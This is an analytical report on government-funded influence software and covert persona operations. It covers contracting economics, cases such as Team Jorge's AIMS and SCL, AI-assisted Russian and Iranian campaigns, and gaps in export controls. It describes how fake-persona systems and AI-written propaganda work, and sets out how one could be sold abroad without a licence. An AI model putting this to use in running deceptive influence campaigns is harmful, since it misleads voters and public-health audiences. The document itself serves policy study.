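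These results are relevant to influence software because American agencies buy some of it through similar small-business programmes. They suggest that a general invitation to improve audience analysis would encourage more private investment than a detailed order for one unusual feature. But the study covers first-phase awards, and Accrete's $15 million from AFWERX came at a much later stage.

Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about the Pentagon as a customer for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. The decision-makers generally found the Pentagon attractive, but Bowne concluded that its contract rules and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. A government has less influence over a technology if the firms best able to develop it prefer other customers.

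### Which conditions hold for persuasion

The Chinese police had data that companies could not easily get elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues point out that government data may have no effect on commercial innovation where private data is a good enough substitute. For persuasion, private data is often better than government data, because platforms and retailers can see how people respond, whereas a military unit may struggle to find out whether anyone read its leaflets.

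Governments have some useful records. GoLaxy's Taiwan database reportedly drew on household registrations from closed sources, and intelligence agencies may know a good deal about people who never answer a survey. Such records are more useful for identifying and describing an audience than for changing its mind. A Chinese company that runs a commenting system for a propaganda office might have more valuable records, showing which comments were followed by a drop in complaints. There is no public evidence that companies have used such records to train persuasive models.

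China has a guaranteed market, since thousands of offices there need monitoring software every year. American demand is less reliable. Ntrepid's $2.76 million contract was a single sale, and units that buy commercial tools often renew them a year at a time. A first order can still persuade investors that more will follow. Howell and colleagues think the open Air Force awards work this way.

Firms also need to be able to reuse what they build. A firm can adapt software that tracks suspects through a city to track shoppers through a store. Software that divides an audience into segments or tests messages is just as easy to reuse, and DARPA wanted commercial customers to have the INCAS algorithms. A tool that builds false life histories or writes messages to undermine a government's critics has far fewer lawful buyers, so a company that develops one will probably want the government to cover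 the whole cost.

Secrecy makes reuse harder still, because a company cannot show a secret product to investors or other customers. The Air Force programme had no classified projects, and the Chinese studies relied on published contracts and registered software, so their average results probably overstate how much a secret influence contract adds to commercial development. The government can still get a capability early through a secret contract, and that may be what matters to the people it targets.

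### State contracts beside commercial spending

Meta's advertising revenue was about $160 billion in 2024, according to its annual report, or roughly $18 million an hour. The Ntrepid contract equaled about nine minutes of that revenue, and a year of INCAS about 50 minutes. Peraton's order for information operations, which could reach $979 million over several years, would equal a little over two days. China's whole opinion-monitoring industry earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $500 million, it equals just over one day.

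Corporate investment in AI is even larger. Stanford University's AI Index put it at about $252 billion worldwide in 2024, nearly 17,000 times the yearly budget of INCAS.

Both commercial figures overstate spending on persuasion research. Advertising revenue also pays for staff, data centres and profits, and much AI investment goes to companies whose products have nothing to do with influence. The government figures are too low because they leave out secret contracts. But even if secret spending were 100 times the INCAS budget, or $1.5 billion a year, it would be less than 1 per cent of one company's advertising revenue. Secret government spending is therefore unlikely to be large enough to determine how quickly persuasion technology as a whole develops.

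### How a small buyer can pay for most of one feature

The same figures reveal much less about a feature that few businesses want. Take software that maintains lasting false identities with consistent life histories. Every number in this example is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic clear:

1. Businesses spend $10 billion a year developing software to study audiences and write messages.
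2. Only $1 million of that goes on lasting false identities, for customers such as fraudsters and corporate investigators.
3. Governments spend $20 million a year developing influence software, including $4 million on lasting false identities.
4. A much better version of this feature needs $10 million of work in total.
5. Everyone's work adds up without duplication, and private spending stays the same whatever governments do.

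Governments then account for 0.2 per cent of all spending but 80 per cent of spending on this feature. Together, governments and private buyers spend $5 million a year on it and finish it in two years, whereas private buyers alone would take ten. Government money therefore brings the feature forward by eight years but makes almost no difference to persuasion software in general.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

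| Change to the example | Government share of spending on the feature | Time needed with government money | Time needed without it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| Private buyers spend $10 million a year on the feature | 29% | About 9 months | 1 year | About 3 months |
| Better general AI models halve the remaining cost at the end of each year | 80% | 1.5 years | About 3.4 years | Just under 2 years |
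| Governments keep their work secret and cannot use private work | 80% | 2.5 years for governments, 10 for everyone else | 10 years | 7.5 years for governments, none for others |

The second row shows why the size of the private market matters. That size is also the hardest number to find, because fraudsters don't disclose their research spending. The third row may be the most realistic for features that depend on writing, since commercial models have made fluent text very cheap. It would apply less to features that depend on restricted data.

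The assumption that private spending stays the same could also be wrong. The time gained would be longer if companies spent more of their own money, and shorter if they spent less because a government was paying.

### Speed

There is little reason to think that government money has noticeably sped up persuasion technology in general. The studies show that contracts can add to private effort, but mainly where the government has data that firms need, pays for a large share of an industry's research, or leaves firms free to suggest their own ideas. The first two conditions are mostly missing for persuasion. Government money could bring a narrow covert feature forward by anything from a few months to several years, depending on private demand, which nobody has measured.

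Better data could reduce this uncertainty. In the United States, researchers would need the scores of winning and losing applicants in competitions for influence software, and the firms' research spending before and after. There may be too few such competitions for a reliable answer. China offers a better chance. Researchers could match the roughly 3,100 notices that ChinaFile analysed with the official software register that Beraja and colleagues used, then check whether monitoring companies released more products after winning contracts, counting commercial products separately. This would still not show whether the software persuaded anyone.

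### Direction

The case that governments change what firms build is stronger. After firms won data-rich police contracts, their output of government software grew by a much larger percentage than their output of commercial software. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, reports that firms that won contracts after unrest produced more surveillance software in particular. In a 2021 version of the police-data paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses.

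The later results suggest that making products for the government need not reduce a firm's commercial output. Contracts that followed unrest led to at least as much commercial software as other police contracts did. Firms seem to have added products for the police to what they were already making. If influence contractors behave the same way, government demand could lead a company to add a covert product line without slowing its ordinary business, and an outsider who looked only at its commercial products would see no change.

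The Air Force results suggest that a detailed request may not produce what was requested. Winning a conventional award did not make a firm more likely to get the later contract that the military would need in order to use its technology. US Special Operations Command may therefore never get the software it wants for suppressing dissent, particularly if the best AI companies don't want the work.

To settle the direction of influence, researchers would need dated descriptions of a product from before the government's request, at delivery, and at its next commercial release. If a covert feature was missing from the first description and present in the second, the government's request probably led the company to build it. Researchers would also have to check whether a private customer had asked for the same feature at about the same time. Ntrepid's unreleased proposal could provide the first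 description for the 2010 persona software.

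## Where state-funded tools spread, and what the campaigns achieved

In the known cases of spillover from state-funded influence work, people and methods have spread more often than software. Private money sometimes came before state money. Most of the exposed campaigns got little attention.

### HBGary Federal's corporate pitch

HBGary Federal was one of the firms that registered interest in the military's 2010 persona contract. Its parent company had set it up to handle government work, according to The Fortnightly Review. In February 2011 the hacker collective Anonymous released thousands of its emails, some of which discussed persona software. Boing Boing's *HBGary's high-volume astroturfing technology and the Feds who requested it* (2011) concluded that the firm had apparently developed the software in response to a federal request. If so, the request was enough to get the firm to work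 on the software, presumably at its own expense, since the contract went to Ntrepid.

The emails also showed the firm looking for private customers. In late 2010 it joined two other government contractors, Palantir and Berico, in proposing to monitor and possibly disrupt left-leaning critics of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce’s critics* (2011), they pitched the plan to the Chamber's law firm and at one point thought it could be worth $2 million. In one report, they suggested planting a false document for activists to publish and creating two fake insiders to discredit activist groups.

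The three companies used their defence work to sell their service. emptywheel's *Themis Applies JSOC Techniques to Citizens “Extorting” from Corporate Clients* (2011) reports that their proposal compared the planned service to the cycle that Joint Special Operations Command uses to find and attack its targets. emptywheel was appalled, but conceded that the proposal's diagram was a fancy way to present ordinary analysis. The companies seem to have been selling their military reputation at least as much as any military method.

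The Chamber said that it had not known about the proposals and that nobody had paid the firms on its behalf. There is no evidence that the firms carried out the plans, and running two fake insiders would not have required special software. State demand probably came first in this case, but there is no sign that a government paid for HBGary Federal's persona software or that a private client bought it.

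Privacy SOS's *Company that does sock puppet propagandizing for US military* describes another Ntrepid product, the Tartan Influence Model, which maps the relationships within a group. In its promotional material, Ntrepid used American anarchists as the example and claimed to have identified 894 relationships among them. The targets had shifted from foreign to domestic, but the intended customers were still government intelligence and security organisations. No public evidence connects the program to Ntrepid's persona software.

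### SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

SCL is the usual example of military persuasion methods reaching elections, but it seems to have earned private money before it won defence contracts. Wikipedia's article *SCL Group* says that the company expanded into military and political work after early commercial success.

SCL's defence contracts came before Cambridge Analytica. Christopher Wylie, research director at both companies until the end of 2014, lists the British and American defence departments and several NATO militaries among SCL's clients in *A Response to Misstatements in Relation to Cambridge Analytica*. openDemocracy reports that Brittany Kaiser, Cambridge Analytica's development director, said in 2016 that the company had mostly used its methods in defence, and "now we decided to start building up a database to work in politics". Former employees told CNN (2018) that SCL's contracts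 to change the behaviour of foreign populations suited the aims of Steve Bannon, the conservative strategist who helped to shape Cambridge Analytica. The contracts also helped the company advertise itself, and its representatives boasted of a client list that included the CIA and NATO, according to The New York Review of Books.

Little of the database itself came from defence work, which mainly gave the political work staff, a way of analysing audiences and a reputation. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents in its investigation. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the companies had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters. They combined it with personality predictions for about 30 million voters, which a Cambridge academic, Aleksandr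 Kogan, had derived from Facebook data. Most of their modelling used widely available software libraries, and the regulator saw no proprietary technology in it.

The regulator also doubted that the models worked as well as the company claimed. They had some success predicting the traits of people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of SCL's own staff were sceptical. The ICO thought the company had probably exaggerated when it advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. It could not tell whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, and it found no involvement by the company in Britain's 2016 referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

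Political clients had complaints too. Fortune (2018) relays a report that Cambridge Analytica sold Ted Cruz's presidential campaign on a powerful targeting tool, Ripon, that did not exist. According to the ICO, SCL did commission a tool of that name in early 2014, but it was for organising visits, phone calls and emails to voters.

The military version of SCL's method did no better in official evaluations. Briant reports in OCCRP's *Governments Have Failed to Learn from the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2020) that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory evaluated it in 2011 and 2014, with inconclusive results both times. Even so, the US State Department later paid SCL $496,232, without inviting other bids, to study potential recruits to the Islamic State group, a job that called for 50 to 75 interviews. In its justification, the department praised SCL's special ability to design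 "influence campaigns that work", according to documents obtained by the Center for Public Integrity.

SCL's work also reached an authoritarian government, as Briant had feared military technology might. The Center for Public Integrity reports that an SCL affiliate declared a $166,500 social media campaign for the United Arab Emirates that urged a boycott of Qatar. The declaration shows who paid for the campaign, but not whether it used anything SCL had learned from Western armies.

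SCL's training business survived the scandal. Briant found that SCL's director of operations founded Emic Consulting a week before the group filed for insolvency in 2018, and that Emic sold courses based on SCL's to the Dutch and Canadian militaries. Canada paid C$615,285 in 2019 to train 20 people, or about C$31,000 each.

### Team Jorge's private army

Team Jorge is the clearest known case of persona software for sale to private clients. It was a group of Israeli contractors led by Tal Hanan, a former special forces soldier. In 2022 undercover journalists posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to delay an election, and Hanan quoted them about €6 million. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes the software he showed them, AIMS, which listed more than 30,000 fake profiles and wrote ten tweets critical of Chad's government in 12 seconds. One of Hanan's associates claimed that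 a single operator could run 300 profiles, compared with the ten that the US Air Force had asked for.

The journalists verified that the accounts existed by asking Hanan to spread a rumour that a famous emu had died. They then traced the accounts to about 20 campaigns on almost every continent. Some apparently served private interests. In one, the fake profiles attacked a British health agency that was investigating a laboratory over false COVID-19 test results. The laboratory's owner said it had never heard of Hanan. The journalists could not always identify the client. Hanan also boasted that he had worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. This is hard to verify, and a candidate may win for other reasons. He denied wrongdoing.

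There is no public evidence that a government paid for AIMS. Governments had trained several of the people around Hanan, including a former member of Israel's domestic intelligence service, so some public money went into their skills. According to Peoples Dispatch, Hanan told the journalists that intelligence agencies, companies and political campaigns could use his services. The earliest known trace of the software is a 2017 offer to Cambridge Analytica, seven years after the Air Force's notice.

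That date is too late to show that private demand for lasting personas came first. But AIMS gave its profiles detailed backstories, a feature that in 2010 had seemed to interest mainly governments. Political and business clients evidently wanted it too. The larger this private market is, the less government money sped up the feature's development. Private and state clients are also hard to separate when a customer is a president seeking to stay in office.

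### Chinese systems abroad

State support clearly came first for the Chinese systems that Vanderbilt University researchers described in May 2026. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the system that censors China's internet. Like GoLaxy, Geedge grew out of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. The files show it exported systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

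These exports monitor and censor internet traffic but do not run personas or write propaganda. The paper reports no foreign sales of GoLaxy's persona system. The exports are indirectly relevant to persuasion because a government that can see what its citizens read and whom they know has excellent data for modelling audiences. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine such records into profiles of people the company deemed "harmful" and predict what they might do. Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear how well this works.

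Other governments bought the technology, so it spread between states without necessarily reaching private users. According to reporting quoted in Schneier on Security's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025), a number of American surveillance and propaganda firms also began as academic projects and grew by pursuing government contracts. Chinese firms that took this path disclose much less about it.

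### From marketing to the military

Skills and methods have also moved from business to the armed forces. Bell Pottinger, a British public relations firm, held a $540 million Pentagon contract for information and psychological operations. Age of Transformation's *UK govt asked Cambridge Analytica Trump team for advice* reports that the firm's work included fake al-Qaeda videos in Iraq, and that Mark Turnbull, who oversaw the contract, later became managing director of Cambridge Analytica. Turnbull moved from public relations to military work to elections, so counting only the last move as spillover would be misleading.

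The Pentagon has since relied more on ordinary advertising, and *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how real users responded. Some added Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, and others asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, about what they had seen. The ads got the military the attention it had lacked, but they also reached people who were ready to check the message.

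### What the exposed campaigns achieved

The fake accounts that came before these advertisements had struggled to find readers. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) evaluated five years of covert pro-Western campaigns, using data that Twitter and Meta supplied after removing the accounts. CyberScoop reported that the campaigns used more than 150 accounts on Twitter and dozens of profiles, pages and groups on Meta's platforms. Risky Business quoted the paper's findings that most of the posts and tweets reviewed got no more than "a handful of likes or retweets", and that only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Its writer thought news about the campaign had probably had more impact than the campaign itself.

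The Record shows two exceptions, videos from the network that went viral on Facebook. A campaign can therefore fail with nearly every post and still occasionally reach a large audience. Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion, because people may believe a post without reacting to it, or share it to mock it. The figures show that few people visibly engaged with the accounts, but they do not measure anyone's opinions.

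The study did not establish who ran the covert accounts. According to Lawfare, the data mixed acknowledged US military activity with a group of covert accounts that gave few clues about who was behind them. Later reporting linked the campaigns to the Pentagon, which reviewed its covert accounts after the study appeared.

The military's campaign against Chinese vaccines could have done much more harm. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions of the operation, in a story also carried by The News International. Their operators posed as Filipinos and disparaged Chinese face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first COVID-19 vaccine available in the Philippines. According to Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the military wanted to counter China's growing influence by making people doubt the safety and effectiveness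 of Chinese vaccines and other aid. Democracy Now! reports that a senior officer told Reuters the aim was to "drag China through the mud" and that he and his colleagues had not considered public health.

The Scientific American opinion article *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* says that President Trump's defence secretary approved the operation and that the Biden administration ended it soon after taking office. The posts put people at risk because anyone who refused Sinovac early on had no other vaccine to take. But no one knows how many people refused it because of the posts, or whether anyone died as a result. Finding out would require data on who saw the posts and whether they were later vaccinated, and a way to separate the campaign's effect from people's other reasons for distrusting a new vaccine.

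AI companies have become another source of evidence, since they can see what operators ask their models to write. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

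Both campaigns did best when they reached people through someone else's audience, and Team Jorge may have done the same. As proof of his reach, Hanan showed the undercover journalists a report on the French news channel BFM TV about sanctions hurting yacht builders in Monaco. The channel suspended the presenter, who said he had followed an intermediary's instructions. Both men denied that any money was paid.

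The Chinese operation that complained about American electricity bills had no such help and attracted little response. OpenAI's reports are limited as evidence because they cover only the operators it caught, and the company has an interest in showing that its product did little damage. OpenAI also cannot see how people use open models on their own computers.

### Why experiments show larger effects

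Chatbots moved people's views by many points in the experiments of 2025 and 2026, but the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. A covert account first has to get someone to notice it, keep reading and reply.

A hypothetical example shows how much reach matters. Suppose an operator wants to influence a million people. Its accounts reach 1,000 of them, and 20 stay for a full conversation. If each of the 20 moves by 12.9 points, which was the immediate effect of AI in the 2026 experiments, the average shift across the million is about 0.00026 points. An advertisement that reached half a million people and moved each by 0.05 points would produce an average shift of 0.025 points, nearly a hundred times as large.

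Social media users also see competing replies, corrections and news from elsewhere, which widens the gap further. When the effect of a conversation fades, an operator cannot easily reach the same people again if a platform has removed its accounts.

Part of the gap may come from measuring different things. Researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group, while investigators of real campaigns mostly count likes, followers and views. A campaign with few likes might still have persuaded some of its few readers. The field evidence is therefore stronger evidence against mass persuasion than against persuasion of a small, well-chosen group, such as the members of a closed forum.

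### Whether the gap is closing

Better models could narrow the gap by making fake accounts more interesting to talk to and more fluent in languages that the operators do not speak. If this were already happening on a large scale, recent campaigns that used AI should have drawn a greater response than the accounts studied in 2022. The social media posts and comments in the campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 drew no greater response. AI helped the Russian operators forge documents, but they also needed a front organisation and local staff to make their claims credible.

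This could change if operators no longer had to find an audience. Many people already discuss politics with chatbots, so a state that could secretly shape a popular chatbot's answers would already have the willing audience that fake accounts lack. None of the exposed campaigns described here did this.

The other possibility is that the successful campaigns are still secret. Investigators may catch mostly careless operators, in which case the known failures are weak evidence about the rest. The vaccine campaign, for example, stayed hidden for about four years. Journalists found most of Team Jorge's campaigns only because Hanan agreed to demonstrate his accounts.

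A campaign can stay secret without being effective, and people with inside access have produced little proof of success. British defence scientists were able to examine SCL's method from within and twice could not tell whether it worked. GoLaxy's claims of success remain unproven. An internal evaluation comparing people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not would be far more convincing. An agency with such a result would have good reason to keep it secret, so hidden success remains possible, especially against small audiences.

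## Export controls and sanctions

An American or European company can sell persona software to most foreign governments without an export licence. Western control lists describe goods and software by technical features, and no entry describes software for running false identities or writing propaganda. Governments can still block a sale because of who is buying, or sanction a contractor for what it has done. China has gone further by restricting exports of a related technology, the software that decides what each app user sees next.

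### How a control list works

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) summarises the American export control system. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department keeps a list of dual-use items and can require a licence to export them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

An exporter starts with the technical descriptions, which can be very narrow. One entry, on both the American and European control lists, covers systems that analyse traffic on a carrier-class network, such as a country's internet backbone, search it for particular people and map their relationships. It would not cover a program that mapped the same relationships from public posts.

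If an item matches an entry, the exporter checks whether the destination requires a licence. An item that matches no entry can usually be exported without one, unless the rules on users and uses apply. These rules can cover ordinary software if the exporter knows that a restricted buyer will receive it. Some software falls outside both kinds of rule because the developer has already published it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 blog essay, traces this exclusion to the First Amendment's free-speech protections.

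### What the Western lists leave out

The most relevant export control lists are the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military items, the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use items, and the common lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement. About 40 countries agree on the Wassenaar lists, and each applies them through its own law. None of these lists mentions influence software, psychological operations or persona management.

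The nearest entry on the Munitions List covers electronic systems and software that use the electromagnetic spectrum and are specially designed for intelligence purposes. The State Department might argue that this includes personas built to gather information, like those Joint Special Operations Command wanted in 2024, but the entry fits propaganda poorly. The list also has a category for classified items, so a classified persona system would need a licence regardless of its function.

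In 2019, Wassenaar members added software for military offensive cyber operations to their munitions list. They were thinking of programs that damage or disrupt an enemy's systems, whereas persona software influences people without disrupting their computers.

In November 2018 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on emerging technologies it might add to its export controls, and gave voice cloning and deepfakes as examples. It did not add either. The AI software it restricted in January 2020 was a narrow type for analysing satellite and aerial images.

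Rules on defence services reach further than the lists because they cover training. An American company needs State Department approval to give military training to foreign forces, which could include a course for an army's influence unit. Training matters because skills have spread from government influence work more often than software has. But the rule would not stop the same instructor from teaching a political consultancy. In July 2024 the State Department proposed covering more kinds of help to foreign intelligence services, but it had not finalised the change by late 2025.

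Commerce's rules on military intelligence are the strictest. Exporters need a licence to send any item subject to US rules, listed or not, to military intelligence organisations in China, Russia and several other countries. A separate rule restricts how Americans may help these organisations, even with software the other rules do not cover. But propaganda departments and police forces do not count as military intelligence, and most buyers of influence software in China are civilian.

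There is one claim that a government controlled the export of a persuasion method. Brittany Kaiser, formerly of Cambridge Analytica, told a British parliamentary committee in April 2018 that she had found documents in which SCL's co-founder, Nigel Oakes, wrote that Britain had required export approval for SCL's version of target audience analysis until 2015. Her evidence was second-hand, and SCL had an interest in telling clients that its method was as powerful as a weapon. If she was right, Britain controlled a method that the government's own scientists could not show to be effective.

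### Whether audience monitoring fits the EU rule

Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) is broader than the American lists. It can require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain how to apply it. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and arms control, the guidelines are mainly meant to help exporters decide when to alert the authorities.

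The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use product "specially designed" for watching people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer or telecommunications systems. Any one of these four activities is enough, so a program that collects posts and sorts the people who wrote them by political belief meets this part of the definition.

It is less clear whether the surveillance is covert. People who post publicly know that strangers can read their posts, but few expect a foreign ministry to keep a file on their opinions. The Council says that gathering people's data in public spaces can count as covert if someone diverts it to a purpose they don't know about. The same reasoning could apply to public posts.

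Most audience monitoring software falls outside the definition because it is not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. That term applies only if covert surveillance was the product's main purpose when the company developed it, and the guidelines exclude software for purely commercial uses such as marketing and measuring user satisfaction. A brand-monitoring program would probably remain outside the definition even if the company later sold it to a police force. The case for excluding a system built from the start to profile dissidents would be much weaker.

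The exporter must also know about the intended abuse. A theoretical risk is not enough, but the company has to make proper enquiries. Warning signs include a buyer's close ties to a repressive government or past misuse of a similar product. The Council counts free expression and free elections among the rights at stake, which leaves some room to treat a covert campaign against voters as a serious violation. An exporter who knows of such a plan must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

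The part of a persona system that writes and posts messages is not surveillance. If a company combines it with monitoring software, the guidelines allow officials to judge the system as a whole, even where the separate parts would not be covered on their own. But a system whose main purpose is to persuade still does not meet the definition. The clause is therefore most useful against the profiling that comes before a campaign.

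### China's listing and the TikTok sale

On 28 August 2020 China's commerce and science ministries added personalised recommendation technology based on data analysis to the country's catalogue of restricted exports. This software uses a person's past behaviour to predict what will hold their attention. A Chinese company needs official approval before it negotiates an export of the technology in detail, and then a licence for the contract.

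Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Any sale that included the recommendation algorithm now needed Beijing's consent as well. ByteDance said within days that it would comply with the new rule.

The restriction still mattered five years later. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or face a ban. Chinese officials said in September 2025 that the plan under discussion involved licensing the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent of a new American joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

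China's listing is the clearest case of an export control on a technology related to persuasion, and it gave Beijing real bargaining power. But conditions were favourable, because one company owned the algorithm, had kept the code secret and could not sell the business at full value without it. Persona software, by contrast, has many possible makers. China also restricted the technology for reasons other than its ability to manipulate people, so the listing is weak evidence that a government's control on harmful persuasion could work.

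The wording might also cover a Chinese system that matches propaganda to each reader's interests. If so, Beijing could block its export, but would have little reason to when the buyer was a friendly government.

### The American rule on model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, to the Commerce Control List. The control did not apply to open-weight models, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Closed models above the threshold were also exempt if they were weaker than the best open-weight models.

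Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would have done little to limit persona systems, because a contractor could have used an open model. In the 2025 experiments, persuasion training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. BIS removed the entry for model weights, along with most of the rest of the rule, on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

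On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated concern was that someone could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the requirement the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access about two weeks later, after Commerce relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

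The letter relied on the military intelligence rule but applied to nearly all foreigners, and Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses it had in mind. Harvard Law Review also doubts that answering a user's question counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

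At the end of 2026, no entry on the US control list covers model weights, but Commerce can still try to restrict a particular company's model by letter. The November rule that removed the entry mainly concerns chips. BIS (2026) describes the purpose of the rule as stopping companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule's threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A contractor using an open model to write posts would need far fewer, but the rule could still affect one that shared a data centre with larger Chinese customers.

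### Sanctions and entity listings

When the government imposes sanctions, it names a company or person, so it doesn't have to describe the technology. The United States has two main kinds. Financial sanctions freeze the target's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. The Entity List is narrower and requires a licence for exports to the companies on it. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on that list (BIS, 2025).

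The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow influence contractor, in July 2023, and the US Treasury did the same in March 2024. The Treasury also sanctioned the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, and a partner company, Structura. It said they had worked for the Russian president's office on a network of more than 60 websites that imitated real news organisations, part of the Doppelgänger campaign.

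The campaign continued, and in September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 internet domains that it linked to the operation. Researchers at Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics reported in January 2025 that Meta had run more than 8,000 political advertisements from the agency, worth about $338,000, between August 2023 and October 2024. Sanctions may have made payments harder, but for at least a year they did not stop the agency from advertising with Meta, which was legally obliged to refuse its money. The agency's main client, the Russian government, could pay it inside Russia.

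No government has publicly announced sanctions or an export listing against GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose leaked papers describe an automated propaganda system. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that US officials approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List but delayed the additions to avoid friction with Beijing. It is unclear whether GoLaxy is one of them.

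In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five other Chinese companies over the theft of AI technology, under the law named in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). It linked the companies to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in response, according to the Associated Press story *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

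Adding GoLaxy to the Entity List would probably do it limited harm. The company already uses Chinese open models, and one of its investors, Sugon, has stayed in business while on the list. Financial sanctions might deter foreign customers and suppliers, but most of the industry's income comes from Chinese offices.

### A sale to a foreign ministry

Suppose an American firm builds a persona system around an open-weight model. It trains the model further on its own recorded conversations, writes a dashboard for running the accounts and adds a module that collects public posts. A foreign ministry wants to buy the system, with a month's training, to influence voters in a neighbouring country. Neither country is under a US embargo. The firm's lawyer might work through the sale like this:

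1. The original model is outside the export rules because its developer has published it. The firm's additions are inside them because the firm has kept them private.
2. Nothing in the additions matches the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List. The dashboard's encryption may need some paperwork, but ordinary encryption rarely prevents a sale.
3. The ministry is on neither the Entity List nor a sanctions list. It is also civilian, so the military intelligence rule does not apply unless the firm knows that a restricted military unit will get the software.
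4. The training is not a defence service, because the software is not on the Munitions List and the students are diplomats.
5. Commerce has not sent the firm a letter requiring a licence.

The firm can probably ship the system without asking anyone, even though it knows that the ministry intends to deceive foreign voters. The rules barely consider that purpose. A few changes to the facts would matter much more:

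| Change to the case | Likely result under US rules |
|---|---|
| The buyer is a Chinese military intelligence unit | The firm needs a licence, even for unlisted software |
| The firm only helps that unit set up the published model | It probably still needs a licence, because of the limits on help from Americans |
| The ministry buys through a company on the Entity List | The firm needs a licence for its own software |
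| The firm trains a foreign army's influence unit | It probably needs State Department approval |
| The firm runs the system in the US and sells the ministry access | A licence is less likely, since BIS has treated cloud computing as a service |
| Commerce sends the firm a letter about the product | The firm needs a licence or has to challenge the letter |

A German firm would reach much the same conclusion about the dashboard. It would have to examine the module that collects posts more closely, especially if the ministry's government had a record of persecuting critics abroad. If the firm had designed the module for marketing, Article 5 would probably not apply. A Chinese firm might need a licence under the 2020 listing if the system chose messages according to each reader's behaviour.

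### The case for new controls, and the objections

The best precedent for a new control is the existing one on hacking tools. Governments control the systems that create, direct and deliver "intrusion software", but not the intrusion software itself. A new entry on the control list could similarly cover complete systems for running covert personas, but not the language models they use. Officials would then learn about sales that now leave no public trace, and could refuse sales to governments that persecute their critics.

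Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model if they target the right chokepoints. For persona systems, the most likely chokepoint is the contractor, who supplies the private software, accounts and training. Governments would not need to pay the contractor Team Jorge about €6 million if they could do all this themselves.

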